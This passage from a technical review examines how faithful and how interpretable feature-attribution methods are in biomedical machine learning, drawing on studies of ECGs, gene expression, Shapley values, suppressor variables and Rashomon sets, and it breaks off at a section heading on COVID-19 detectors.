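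Results from photographs may not carry over to medical data. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (March 2026) tested 12 attribution methods on electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. They trained 90 networks on about 871,000 recordings, ten networks for each of nine diagnoses, and then randomised the weights of one network that detected atrial fibrillation. For most methods, the correlation between the new maps and the originals fell to about zero. Three methods kept some correlation even when every layer was random: guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) and the plain gradient, which had passed this test on photographs.

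### Altering the highlighted features

Arends and colleagues also checked whether the highlighted parts of an ECG mattered to the predictions. They replaced the highest-scoring 1% of data points in each recording with values interpolated from their neighbours, plus some noise, and repeated this until they had altered 30%. After each step they measured the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a model gives a random patient with the diagnosis a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and all the models scored above 0.95 before any data were altered.

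| Method | Correlation with original map after full randomisation | AUROC after altering the top 30% |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Some remains | about 0.50 |
| Plain gradient | Some remains | about 0.65 |
| Gradient × input | Near zero | about 0.65 |
| DeepSHAP | Near zero | about 0.65 |
| Grad-CAM | Near zero | 0.92 |

The two tests rank the methods in nearly opposite order. Grad-CAM, the most common method in medical imaging, depends on the learned weights but highlighted parts of the ECG that were largely unnecessary for the networks' predictions. SmoothGrad highlighted the points that mattered most, but its maps partly persisted after randomisation. A researcher who ran only one test could have reached the opposite conclusion about either method from someone who ran only the other.

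The alteration test can mislead because an altered ECG may look unlike anything in the training data, and the network may then fail because the input is strange rather than because it has lost important information. Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo (2024), in *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods*, describe two remedies. One is to retrain the network on altered data, but this tests a different network from the one that needed explaining. The other is to include altered examples in the original training data, so that the network has already learned to handle them.

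Good average performance can also hide poor explanations for individual patients. Wei and colleagues applied six explanation methods to one synthetic and 20 public datasets of time series, including ECGs. In an example from the synthetic data, altering the 15% of points that DeepSHAP ranked highest reduced the model's normalised score by 0.66 on average. For some individual series, the score barely changed, and the highlighted points were scattered instead of clustering on the burst of activity that distinguished the classes. Part of this variation comes from the model, because its prediction changes more easily for a case near the boundary between two classes.

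### Planting a known answer

To test an explanation method against a known answer, researchers can build the data themselves. They might insert a known binding site into random DNA or artificial lesions into healthy brain scans, train a network to detect the addition, and check whether the explanation highlights it. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Applying interpretable machine learning in computational biology*, report that several benchmarks with a known ground truth have compared explanation methods, and that no method was consistently best. They doubt that artificial data capture the complexity of real biology, so where possible they prefer real data with a known mechanism, such as the DNA patterns to which well-studied proteins bind.

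A planted signal establishes which part of the data is informative, but the network may have learned something else. If a network detects artificial lesions by a slight blur at their edges, a faithful heat map will highlight the edges and score poorly when compared with the whole lesion. Similarly, *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients among the methods that give importance to suppressor variables, which would count as an error in a benchmark even if the model uses them. To separate the explanation's mistakes from the network's, the experimenter also has to delete the planted signal and see whether the prediction changes.

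Arends and colleagues used real ECGs, for which no one knows the correct heat map, so they could not check their maps against it. Their tests can show that a map changes too little when the model's weights change, or that it highlights points of little use to the model.

### When methods disagree

Researchers often apply several explanation methods to the same prediction and get different answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 21 had often run into this. The interviewees cared less about the exact scores than about which features ranked highest, their order, and their signs.

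The team turned these concerns into measures. Suppose one method ranks genes A, B, C, D and E highest, in that order, and another ranks B, A, C, F and G highest. The lists share three of five genes, so their feature agreement is 0.6. Only C has the same position in both, so their rank agreement is 0.2.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on criminal records, loan applications, news articles and photographs. For the news articles, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, so two methods typically put about one word or none in the same position. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same superpixels. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. In a separate online study, people who work with such methods saw pairs of conflicting explanations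 and were asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

None of these datasets was biomedical, but the ECG study found the same pattern. Correlations between maps from different families of methods were uniformly low, while the correlation between maps from two closely related methods, GradientSHAP and a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, reached 0.96.

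Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things, as in the example of the risk model with a gene variant and smoking. Similar methods may share the same errors, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right.

Chen and colleagues recommend using several methods with varied settings, then using known biology or laboratory experiments to resolve disagreements between the results. This works best if the methods differ from each other and the researcher has first decided what question the scores should answer. For example, a researcher who wants to know which gene to switch off will find the effect of removing each gene more useful than a score that divides the prediction fairly among the genes.

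### Small changes to the input and repeated training

Chen and colleagues also report that small changes to the input often change attributions substantially, including those from SHAP and LIME. This is a practical problem in biology because measurements are noisy. If a second blood sample from the same patient gives nearly the same values and the same prediction but a different list of important proteins, the researcher has little reason to pursue either list.

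Yet an unstable explanation can be faithful. In the network described earlier, the output equals the input between 0 and 1, then stays at 1 for larger inputs. The gradient is 1 at an input of 0.99 and 0 at 1.01. Both values are correct, because the slope changes abruptly at 1. Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of zero, gives 0.99 and 1 for the same two inputs. The gradient's instability shows that the slope at one point, though accurate there, is a poor summary of the model.

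Explanations can also change when a model is retrained. Arends and colleagues compared saliency maps from networks that were trained on the same ECGs for the same diagnosis and differed only in their random starting weights. The average correlation between the maps ranged from 0.29 for guided Grad-CAM to 0.82 for SmoothGrad. Some of this variation may reflect real differences between the networks, because equally accurate models can rely on different features. Whatever the cause, a researcher who explains a single network cannot tell which highlighted features would reappear after retraining.

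### Models that hide what they use

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that someone can deliberately make an explanation misleading. They used data on criminal defendants, communities and loan applicants to build models that decided purely by race or gender, then disguised those models. In the LIME tests, the disguised models made the same decisions as the originals on every test case, but LIME ranked an irrelevant feature first for every case in two of the datasets and for 91% in the third. SHAP was somewhat harder to fool. In the simplest version of the experiment, it did not rank race or gender first in 84% to 100% of cases, and the disguised models made the same decisions as the originals in 75% to 91%.

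The deception is possible because LIME and SHAP query the model on artificial records, many of which don't resemble any real person's. A model can behave differently on these records without changing its decisions about real people. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) introduced a defence that detects such models and recovers more faithful explanations. It worked better for SHAP than for LIME, because SHAP's artificial records are more realistic.

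Scientists rarely have a motive to disguise their own models, but explanations that rely on unrealistic inputs can still mislead them. A model is trained on realistic inputs, so its response to impossible ones is partly a matter of chance. If an explanation method fills in missing genes with values that never occur together in a living cell, its scores partly reflect how the model happens to respond to those combinations.

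### What SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot reveal

Suppose a researcher sees a positive SHAP value for a gene and concludes that raising the gene's activity a little would raise the predicted risk. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this inference can be no better than a guess. Their result applies to methods with two properties:

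- A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average baseline prediction.
- It is linear if, whenever a model simply adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the score it would get on its own.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. Designers usually regard these properties as strengths, but they also create the problem.

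Take a model with one input, the activity of a gene. The patient's value is 2 and the baseline is 0. With only one feature, completeness leaves no choice, so the score must be *h*(2) − *h*(0). Consider three possible models:

- Model P predicts a risk equal to the gene's activity. It gives 0 at the baseline and 2 for the patient, so the score is 2. Near the patient, risk rises with activity.
- Model Q rises from 0 at the baseline to 2.5 at an activity of 1.5, then falls by one point for each further unit of activity. It also gives 2 for the patient, so the score is again 2, but near the patient risk falls with activity.
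- Model R starts at 2, falls to 1.5 at an activity of 1.5, and from there on equals the activity. It gives 2 both at the baseline and for the patient, so the score is 0. Near the patient it behaves exactly like model P.

A positive score can therefore occur whether risk rises or falls, and a score of zero can occur even when the effect is strong. The example extends by linearity to models with many inputs. If a network took 20,000 genes, responded to this one as P, Q or R does, and ignored the rest, the gene's score would be the same as before.

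Any rule for deciding from the score whether risk rises or falls has to treat P and Q alike, because both have a score of 2. A rule that outputs "rises" 70% of the time for that score is right 70% of the time about P and 30% of the time about Q. The two rates add up to 100%, as they would for a coin toss. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for any two local behaviours a researcher might want to tell apart, no rule based on these scores can guarantee a higher total across all models with those behaviours.

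The theorem assumes continuous features, a baseline that lies at least partly outside the range of interest, and a class of models flexible enough to bend as Q and R do. Ordinary ReLU networks are flexible enough, but linear regressions are not, and their scores do reveal the effect of a change. The authors expect a similar result for features with more than a few distinct values, but the theorem does not directly cover DNA letters.

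It is also a worst-case result. SHAP gives the correct difference from the baseline for all three models, and networks trained on real data might rarely resemble Q or R. The team therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on the location of proteins in *E. coli*. They tested how well the methods could predict whether raising or lowering a feature within 10% of its range would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images, where each feature was a single pixel.

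Bilodeau and colleagues cite an example of this mistaken inference in medical research. A study of cancer trials took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of how treatment affects survival. Model R shows that even a value of zero does not establish this.

The theorem does not apply when a researcher queries the model directly. To learn how the predicted risk responds to a gene, she can change the gene's value, run the model again and compare the outputs. This works because the new outputs show the response itself, whereas an attribution combines that response with the model's behaviour at a distant baseline in a single number. In-silico mutagenesis applies this method to DNA.

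Querying a model directly takes many runs when features have to change together. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of testing whether a model responds to any joint change of up to 5% in ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray. If the output cannot change faster than a known rate, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a response of more than 1% with over 90% probability and no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

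### The cost of exact explanations

Computing an exact explanation to avoid these problems soon becomes impractical as the number of genes grows. For example, finding the smallest set of genes whose values fix a prediction, whatever values the other genes take, can involve too many candidate sets, as with exact Shapley values. The program may also have to check a vast number of combinations of the other genes' values to confirm that even one set is sufficient.

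A better algorithm might avoid some of this work, but Oh cites proofs by Bassan and colleagues and by Adolfi and colleagues that many tasks of this kind are NP-hard or worse. Computer scientists know no method that solves NP-hard problems quickly in every case, and most believe that none exists. Researchers may still find exact explanations for small or specially structured models, and approximate ones for large models, but they cannot expect a general program to quickly produce short, exact explanations of every network they train.

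### Should researchers use readable models instead?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has a more basic objection to post-hoc explanation, which *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) quotes and replies to. If an explanation matched the model completely, she argues, it would equal the model, and people could use the explanation and discard the original. An explanation that people need alongside the model must therefore be wrong somewhere. Rudin concludes that for high-stakes decisions, researchers should instead build models that people can read.

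The argument holds for surrogate models. If a network computed exactly 2*A* + *B* + 3*AB*, it would be better to use the formula instead. But a surrogate that matches the network for only 90% of patients misdescribes it for the other 10%, and a clinician may not know which group a patient is in.

However, an explanation can be true without being complete. "Without smoking, this patient's score would fall by 4" is an exact statement about the risk model, though it could not replace the model. Rudin's argument rules out explanations that are simpler than the model and still reproduce all its outputs, but not true answers to narrower questions, which biologists often want.

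Oh also defends approximations. Scientists routinely learn from simplified models they know are partly false, and he argues that they can learn from explanations in the same way if they know where the explanations are inaccurate. He concedes that he has no measurable criteria for how much inaccuracy is acceptable.

Whether researchers can meet Oh's condition depends on the kind of explanation. A surrogate makes predictions, so they can compare it with the trained model on as many inputs as they like. This comparison would reveal the error in the LIME surrogate of the risk model for people with neither risk factor. To test a heat map, researchers must first derive a prediction from it, such as "covering this region will lower the score". Most heat maps are published without such a test, so their readers don't know the limits that Oh's defence requires them to know.

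Hatherley and colleagues offer a different defence, that imperfect explanations can still help clinicians. They cite a study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists with saliency maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions than radiologists who saw only the model's output. They also acknowledge studies in which explanations made teams of people and AI perform worse, and one in which participants trusted empty explanations as much as real ones. These results are relevant to whether to show explanations in a clinic, but they are weak evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model, because a map could help a radiologist by drawing attention to a suspicious area whether or not the model relied on it.

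Models designed to be readable remove the faithfulness problem only if people can read them. Chen and colleagues describe networks whose hidden units correspond to genes and biological pathways. P-NET is one of these, but its developers still used a post-hoc method to score the units, so the explanation can again differ from the model. When the inputs already have biological names, as in a table of blood tests, researchers can fit a short regression or a small decision tree first and use a network only if it predicts clearly better on new patients.

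Models trained on tissue scans or long DNA sequences have no named inputs, so researchers may still need a post-hoc explanation to suggest what to measure. If the explanation is unfaithful, they may waste an experiment, but they will not report a false finding as long as they test the suggested feature itself.

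## What an explanation can say about the data behind the model

Even if an explanation describes its model exactly, a researcher studying a disease still has to work out what the explanation implies about patients. This is difficult because biological measurements tend to rise and fall together. For example, genes share regulators, and many blood markers respond to the same inflammation. As a result, a model may ignore an informative marker or use one that has no association with the disease.

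### True to the model or true to the data

Marginal Shapley values fill in unknown features from randomly chosen patients, while conditional ones use patients who share the known features. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither version is better in general. It recommends marginal ("interventional") values for explanations that are "true to the model", and conditional ("observational") values for those that are "true to the data".

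Take two blood markers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9. The trained model uses only the first marker, so *h* = *x*₁. A patient who scores 1 on both markers receives a prediction of 1, compared with an average of 0. The two versions differ in what they expect the model to predict when only some markers are known:

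| Known markers | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| *x*₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| *x*₂ only | 0 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley rule averages each marker's contribution over the two orders in which the markers can enter. In the marginal version, *x*₁ adds 1 in either order and *x*₂ adds nothing, so the values are 1 and 0. In the conditional version, the order matters. If *x*₂ enters first, it raises the expected prediction from 0 to 0.9, because patients who score 1 on *x*₂ average 0.9 on *x*₁. Adding *x*₁ then contributes 0.1. If *x*₁ enters first, it adds 1 and *x*₂ adds nothing. The averages are 0.55 for *x*₁ and 0.45 for *x*₂.

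Marginal values show which inputs this prediction depends on, while conditional values measure how much a person should revise their guess of the prediction after learning the patient's marker. The second marker is therefore informative by the conditional measure, even though the model never uses it.

Chen and colleagues found the same effect in health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. The marginal values for body mass index were zero, but the conditional values were nonzero because body mass index is correlated with features the model used.

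They then compared marginal and conditional values on two tasks. In the first, they reset loan applicants' features to their averages, which lowered the model's predicted risk of default much more when they followed the order of the marginal values than when they followed the order of the conditional values. The second task, on biological discovery, used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. They picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response by adding up the activity of those 40 plus some noise. They then fitted a lasso regression, which keeps few features and tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values did, because a gene the lasso had dropped could still get credit through a correlated gene it had kept.

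Conditional values are harder to compute because the analyst has to estimate how all the features depend on one another. This took six hours on a laptop for the simulated drug response. The team got similar results in seconds by computing marginal values for an elastic net, a regression that spreads its weight over correlated genes. Both methods produce a better list of candidates for the laboratory, but because they spread credit, the list will include genes that are only correlated with one that affects the response.

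Neither pair of values in the two-marker example shows what causes the disease. Given the same correlation and model, the Shapley values would be identical whether the first marker was a cause of the disease or a consequence. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) describes a version that fills in missing features with the values they would take if someone set the known features by intervention. The researcher must first state which features influence which, and the causal information comes from this assumption. In the example, this version gives 0.55 and 0.45 if the second marker influences the first, but 1 and 0 if the first influences the second or if a third factor drives both. These values still describe effects on the model's prediction, which Freiesleben and colleagues point out need not be effects on the disease.

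### Patients who could not exist

Marginal values also depend on the model's predictions for combinations of marker values that almost no real patient has. SHAP calculates the expected prediction when only the first marker is known by setting *x*₁ to 1 and drawing *x*₂ from the whole population. About 16% of these draws fall below −1, but fewer than 1 in 100,000 real patients with an *x*₁ of 1 have an *x*₂ that low.

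This doesn't matter while the model ignores *x*₂. But a second model could also predict *x*₁, except that when *x*₁ exceeds *x*₂ by more than 2, it adds ten times the amount above 2. Only about four patients in a million have such a large gap, so an ordinary test set would not distinguish the two models. For the patient who scores 1 on both markers, the conditional values would barely change, but the marginal values would change from 1 and 0 to about 1.41 and −0.41. These marginal values describe the second model correctly, but they reflect its predictions for combinations of markers that almost no patients have.

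### Markers that help without being associated with the disease

Conditional values avoid impossible patients, but both versions can give credit to a marker unrelated to the disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* gives the example of a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model can predict the disease better by subtracting the level expected at the patient's age. Age is then a suppressor variable, a feature that is unrelated to the outcome but helps the model cancel noise in another feature.

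Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out mathematically what common explanation methods return in such cases. The following is a simplified version of their example. Let *z* be the severity of a disease and *n* be background noise from a laboratory instrument. The two are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The laboratory reports two measurements:

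*x*₁ = *z* + *n*

*x*₂ = *n*

The first measurement alone explains half of the variance in severity, and the second alone explains none. Together they determine severity exactly, so the ideal model is *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂.

A patient with *z* = 0 and *n* = 1 has a value of 1 on both measurements and correctly receives a prediction of 0. The marginal Shapley values are +1 for *x*₁ and −1 for *x*₂. The conditional values depend on the expected severity, which is 0.5 given *x*₁ = 1 alone and 0 given *x*₂ = 1 alone. If *x*₁ enters first, it adds 0.5 and *x*₂ then subtracts 0.5. If *x*₂ enters first, neither measurement changes the expected severity. Averaging over the two orders gives +0.25 for *x*₁ and −0.25 for *x*₂. In both versions, the instrument noise therefore has a Shapley value as large in absolute terms as that of the measurement containing the disease signal.

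The usual safeguards do not detect this. The explanation is faithful, since the model does use *x*₂, and deleting *x*₂ makes the predictions worse. Looking only at the highest-ranked features may not help, because Wilming and colleagues can construct data in which the suppressor has more than twice the weight of the informative feature. Replacing the network with a readable model does not help either, because the ideal model here is already a two-term regression with a coefficient of −1 for the noise.

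*Explainable AI needs formalization* proposes a minimum standard called the statistical association property. A method meets it if every feature it gives a significant non-zero score is associated with the outcome. Pattern is one method that meets this standard in the example. It computes the covariance between each feature and the model's output, which is 1 for *x*₁ and 0 for *x*₂. It succeeds because it uses the data as well as the model's weights. The original version applies to linear models, and two recent extensions, PatternGAM and PatternLocal, adapt it to non-linear ones.

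The standard can miss features that matter only in combination, because it considers one feature at a time. Suppose that half of all people carry one gene variant and, independently, half carry another, and that a disease affects exactly those who carry only one of the two. Neither variant alone is associated with the disease, although together they determine it. A method that met the standard would give both variants a score of zero, even though finding such combinations is one reason to train a flexible model. Before discarding a highlighted feature that has no association with the outcome, a researcher can check whether it correlates with the other highlighted features, because a suppressor is correlated with the measurement it corrects, whereas the two variants are independent of each other.

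*Rule of Thumb* instead uses only real cases. It fits one simple function per feature so that the sum of the functions predicts the model's output as well as possible when only a random selection of features is available. A feature's score is how much a person should revise their guess of the model's output after learning the feature's value. This score can have the opposite sign to the feature's SHAP value. For a 30-year-old whom a model gave a 23.5% probability of diabetes, SHAP showed age raising the prediction, while the new method showed age lowering it.

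The paper argues that perturbing features, as SHAP and LIME do, can lead scientists to incorrect hypotheses. However, its own method doesn't eliminate suppressors. If each measurement in the noise example has an even chance of being available, its formula assigns the patient's *x*₁ a score of about 0.57 and *x*₂ a score of about −0.29.

### Starting from a question about the data

Freiesleben and colleagues suggest choosing the question before the method. Their property descriptors are explanation methods that estimate a stated property of the data distribution, with its uncertainty. They illustrate the procedure with the Portuguese school data, where a neural network predicts each pupil's mathematics grade from everything recorded about the pupil. In outline, it works as follows:

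1. State the question as a quantity. "How are mathematics grades related to Portuguese grades?" becomes "What is the average mathematics grade, *Y*, among pupils with a given Portuguese grade, *X*ₚ?" In symbols, this is E[*Y* | *X*ₚ].
2. Check that the question is identifiable, which means that an ideal model, together with knowledge of how the features are distributed, would settle it. The ideal model *m* for squared error returns the average grade among pupils who share all the recorded features. Averaging its predictions over pupils with the same Portuguese grade gives the answer, because E[*Y* | *X*ₚ] = E[*m*(*X*) | *X*ₚ].
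3. Estimate the answer through the trained model. The researcher puts *h* in place of *m* and averages its predictions for pupils with each Portuguese grade. The resulting curve is called a conditional partial dependence plot.
4. Quantify the error. One part comes from averaging over a limited number of pupils (estimation error) and the other from the difference between the trained model and the ideal one (model error).

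The second step rules out many questions that scientists care about. For example, even an ideal predictor cannot identify whether extra Portuguese lessons would improve mathematics grades, because it only describes how grades in the two subjects are associated among existing pupils.

Some Portuguese grades were rare, so for the third step the team added six copies of the data with each pupil's Portuguese grade moved up or down by 1, 2 or 3 points. Their justification was that a pupil's performance varies from day to day and teachers mark inconsistently. An ordinary partial dependence plot would instead assign each Portuguese grade to every pupil in turn, even pupils very unlikely to have it. In the noise example, the ordinary plot has a slope of 1 for *x*₁ and −1 for *x*₂. The conditional plot has slopes of 0.5 and 0, which correctly shows that the noise alone is uninformative.

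To measure estimation error, the analyst keeps the model and varies the pupils used for averaging. To include model error, the analyst also retrains the network on resampled data. The 95% confidence interval at each grade is then

estimate ± *t* × √variance

where the variance is that of the estimates across repetitions and *t* is a multiplier close to 2. In the school data, mathematics grades rose with Portuguese grades mainly between 8 and 17. The intervals were narrow in that range and wide outside it, where there were few pupils. Most of the uncertainty came from model error, so a researcher who computed an interval for a single trained network would greatly overstate the precision of the curve.

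Even the wider intervals depend on the untestable assumption that the training procedure would produce the ideal model on average. A network that consistently smooths over a sharp biological threshold would violate this assumption, and retraining would not reveal the problem. Freiesleben and colleagues also warn that resampling the same data can make the intervals too narrow.

Different questions can have different answers even with an ideal model and unlimited data. For the two measurements in the noise example, the exact answers are:

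| Question | Method | *x*₁ | *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does expected severity rise per unit if we know only this measurement? | Conditional partial dependence plot | 0.5 | 0 |
| How much does the mean squared error grow without this measurement? | Retraining without it | 1 | 0.5 |
| What is its fair share of the reduction in error? | SAGE, which applies the Shapley rule to a model's error | 0.75 | 0.25 |
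| What is its fair share of the prediction for the patient with *z* = 0 and *n* = 1? | Conditional Shapley values | +0.25 | −0.25 |

This explains an apparent contradiction between two papers. Freiesleben and colleagues count conditional Shapley values among the methods that can describe the data, while *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists them among those that give importance to suppressors. Both are right, because a non-zero conditional value shows that a measurement helps to predict the outcome alongside others, but not that it is associated with the outcome by itself. A biologist looking for a disease marker usually wants the answer in the first row, while someone choosing a panel of laboratory tests may want the one in the second.

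A researcher could also answer the first question without a model, by averaging the recorded outcomes of patients with each value. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, a model is useful mainly when features are easy to collect and outcomes are not, for example because the outcomes lie years in the future. The model can then predict outcomes for patients whose outcomes are still unknown. They advise against using a model when there is a more reliable way to compute the quantity.

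The approach is also hard to apply to images, because few scientific questions are about single pixels. Once a researcher has turned the pixels into a named quantity, ordinary statistics may be enough.

An explanation can estimate a causal effect under special conditions. An ordinary partial dependence plot does so if the model is ideal and the other features adjust for every common cause of the plotted feature and the outcome, without including anything that the plotted feature affects. Researchers need biological knowledge to establish that the features meet these requirements, because predictive accuracy is not evidence of it.

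### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Model error becomes a larger problem when very different models predict equally well, a situation the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. If both markers in the two-marker example predict the disease equally well, one laboratory's model might use only the first and another's only the second. For the same patient, the marginal Shapley values of the two markers would then be 1 and 0 in the first laboratory, and 0 and 1 in the second. Both explanations would be faithful to their models, even though they credit different markers. The conditional values would disagree much less, at 0.55 and 0.45 in the first laboratory and 0.45 and 0.55 in the second.

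Something similar happens in real data. *Harnessing cutting-edge techniques to identify novel gene expression signatures* applied several algorithms to acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, to find groups of genes that predict survival. Only two groups still predicted survival in the testing set: three genes from a regression and ten from a neural network explained with SHAP. The readable models pointed towards fat metabolism and RNA processing, while the explained models pointed towards the cell's internal scaffolding and developmental signals. A laboratory with only one of these results would have had little reason to investigate the biology suggested by the other.

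Explaining the most accurate model may not be a sufficient remedy, because the explanation can still miss the features that determine the outcome. In *Uncovering expression signatures of synergistic drug response*, Janizek, Dincer and colleagues (2021) built 240 datasets, some with artificial features and some with real gene activity from leukaemia patients, and generated each outcome from a known set of features. They compared five ways of ranking the features, including SHAP applied to neural networks and to boosted decision trees. Every method found all the true features when the features were independent and their effects linear, but all did poorly when the features were as strongly correlated as real genes and the effects were non-linear.

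The team also trained 20 models of each of three types on resampled versions of the same data. Across types, models with lower test error found more of the true features, with correlations of −0.77 and −0.82 on two datasets. Within a type, the relationship was not significant. Accuracy can therefore help a researcher choose between, say, a linear model and a neural network, but it is a poor guide to which of 20 similar neural networks has the most informative explanation.

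### Explaining many models together

Janizek and colleagues found that ensembles, which combine the predictions of many models, recovered more of the true features than single models did, and their results varied less. Averaging tended to cancel out features that a single model had picked up by chance and keep the true ones, which recurred across models.

They then applied the method to tumour cells from 285 leukaemia patients, on which another group had tested more than 130 pairs of drugs. They wanted to predict synergy, meaning that two drugs work better together than their separate effects would suggest. Boosted trees predicted best in 53 of 60 comparisons. The team kept adding models until the attributions were stable, which took 100 models.

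Of 15,377 genes, *MEIS1* had the second-strongest positive relationship between its activity and its attribution. Previous research had linked this gene to leukaemia cells that resist the drug venetoclax and resemble a maturing type of white blood cell. Genes that control blood cell development were also over-represented near the top of the ranking (*p* = 0.008). The team concluded that a tumour's stage of development might influence which drug pairs work.

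To check this, they took lists of genes that distinguish immature from mature blood cells in a separate dataset and correlated the activity of those genes with the measured synergy. Many drug pairs that included venetoclax were more synergistic in more mature cancers. This test didn't use the model's predictions, so it is evidence of an association in the data. But the synergy measurements came from the same patients as the training data, so the test could not show whether the association would recur in other patients.

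Averaging over models reduces differences that arise by chance, but it preserves whatever the models have in common. In the noise example, every good model subtracts *x*₂, so an average over 100 of them would still assign importance to the noise. A simple average can also hide disagreement between models. If half of the models rely entirely on one gene and the other half don't use it, the gene's average importance is moderate, even though it isn't moderate in any of the models.

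Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, report the full range of a variable's importance across good models. They start from the Rashomon set, which contains every model of a chosen type whose error is within a small margin ε of the best. This set can be unstable. When they resampled one dataset of 124 cases 500 times, the number of good models ranged from ten to more than ten thousand. In one resample, the importance of one variable ranged from −0.1 to 0.33, so some good models did not need it. In another, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, which would suggest that every good model needed it.

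Their method accounts for both sources of variation. It resamples the data, finds the full set of good models each time, and measures how important a variable is to each model. For any importance level *k*, it then computes

RID(*k*) = average over resamples of (good models with importance at most *k* ÷ all good models)

Each resample counts equally, however many good models it contains. A researcher can read off a gene's typical importance, how much that importance varies, or the share of good models in which the gene matters at all. In simulations, ranges calculated from a single training dataset contained a variable's true importance in new datasets about 95% of the time. Each competing method almost always missed the true importance of at least one variable.

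The team used the method to look for human genes that affect how actively HIV reproduces inside infected cells. Such genes could help researchers find drugs that flush out dormant virus. From data on 74,031 infected cells, the team took all 7,307 cells with high levels of HIV RNA and an equal number with low levels. They kept the 100 measurements that, taken individually, best separated the two groups. They resampled the cells 738 times, enough to bring the error in the estimated shares below 0.05 with 95% confidence. The models were small decision trees, one of the few types for which a computer can list every good model.

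The gene *LINC00486* ranked first, with importance above zero in 78.4% of good trees, averaged over the resamples. No one had previously connected it with HIV, although it can activate a protein complex known to regulate the virus. Three other highly ranked genes, *PDE4D*, *HNRNPA2B1* and *MALAT1*, already had known links to HIV. The range of importance for *LINC00486* included zero in 96.2% of resamples, so a simpler analysis using only the range within each resample would not have singled it out.

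The 78.4% describes small decision trees fitted to these cells, which came from only two donors. It is not the probability that *LINC00486* affects HIV. Resampling cells shows how much the result depends on which cells the team happened to measure, but not how much it would vary between people. The initial selection of 100 measurements would also have removed a gene that matters only in combination with others. The result is still useful for choosing experiments, since testing a gene's role can cost tens of thousands of dollars per donor.

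### Allowing for what no one measured

Every method so far uses only the recorded features, and a gene's importance can change when a study adds another measurement. Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, demonstrate this with data on loans. When the share of an applicant's accounts that carry a balance was the only feature in their models, its importance was clearly above zero. After they added other features, the interval for its importance included zero. They note that statisticians have derived ways to quantify the uncertainty of particular importance measures, including SHAP, but that these do not account for unmeasured variables.

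The UNIVERSE method puts bounds on a feature's importance when a relevant variable was not recorded. Suppose a study failed to record smoking. One ideal model relates the recorded features to the disease among smokers, and another does so among non-smokers. The analyst sets an upper limit on the error either model would have if applied to everyone. The method collects every model whose error is below this limit and reports the lowest and highest importance that any of them gives to a feature. If the limit is correct, the collection includes both unknown models.

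The method also raises the limit to allow for a finite sample. For an error between 0 and 1, a sample of *n* patients, at most *C* good models and a permitted failure rate of δ, it adds

√( ln(*C*/δ) / 2*n* )

With 10,000 models and a failure rate of 5%, the allowance is about 0.078 for 1,000 patients and 0.025 for 10,000. Regularisation, which penalises complex models during training, and measuring importance on a sample each require a further allowance.

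If the lower bound for a gene stays above zero, there is evidence that the gene would still be important to prediction if the study had recorded the missing variable. This is stronger evidence than a high rank in a single model, but it depends on the limit the analyst chose. An analyst who chooses a low limit assumes that the study measured nearly everything relevant, which the recorded data cannot confirm.

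## When the model predicts well for the wrong reasons

A feature can matter to every accurate model and still be a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the label in the collected data for reasons unrelated to the disease, such as how researchers collected the data. For example, surgeons often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole, so a network trained on photographs of moles can learn to detect ink. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists skin markings among the known shortcuts.

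Testing on held-out photographs doesn't usually expose the model's reliance on the ink, because those photographs come from the same clinics. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that test data often share the spurious correlations of the training data, so accuracy stays high throughout development. A faithful explanation would highlight the ink, and a dermatologist would see the problem at once, but other shortcuts are much harder to recognise.

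### COVID-19 detectors that recognised the source of the image

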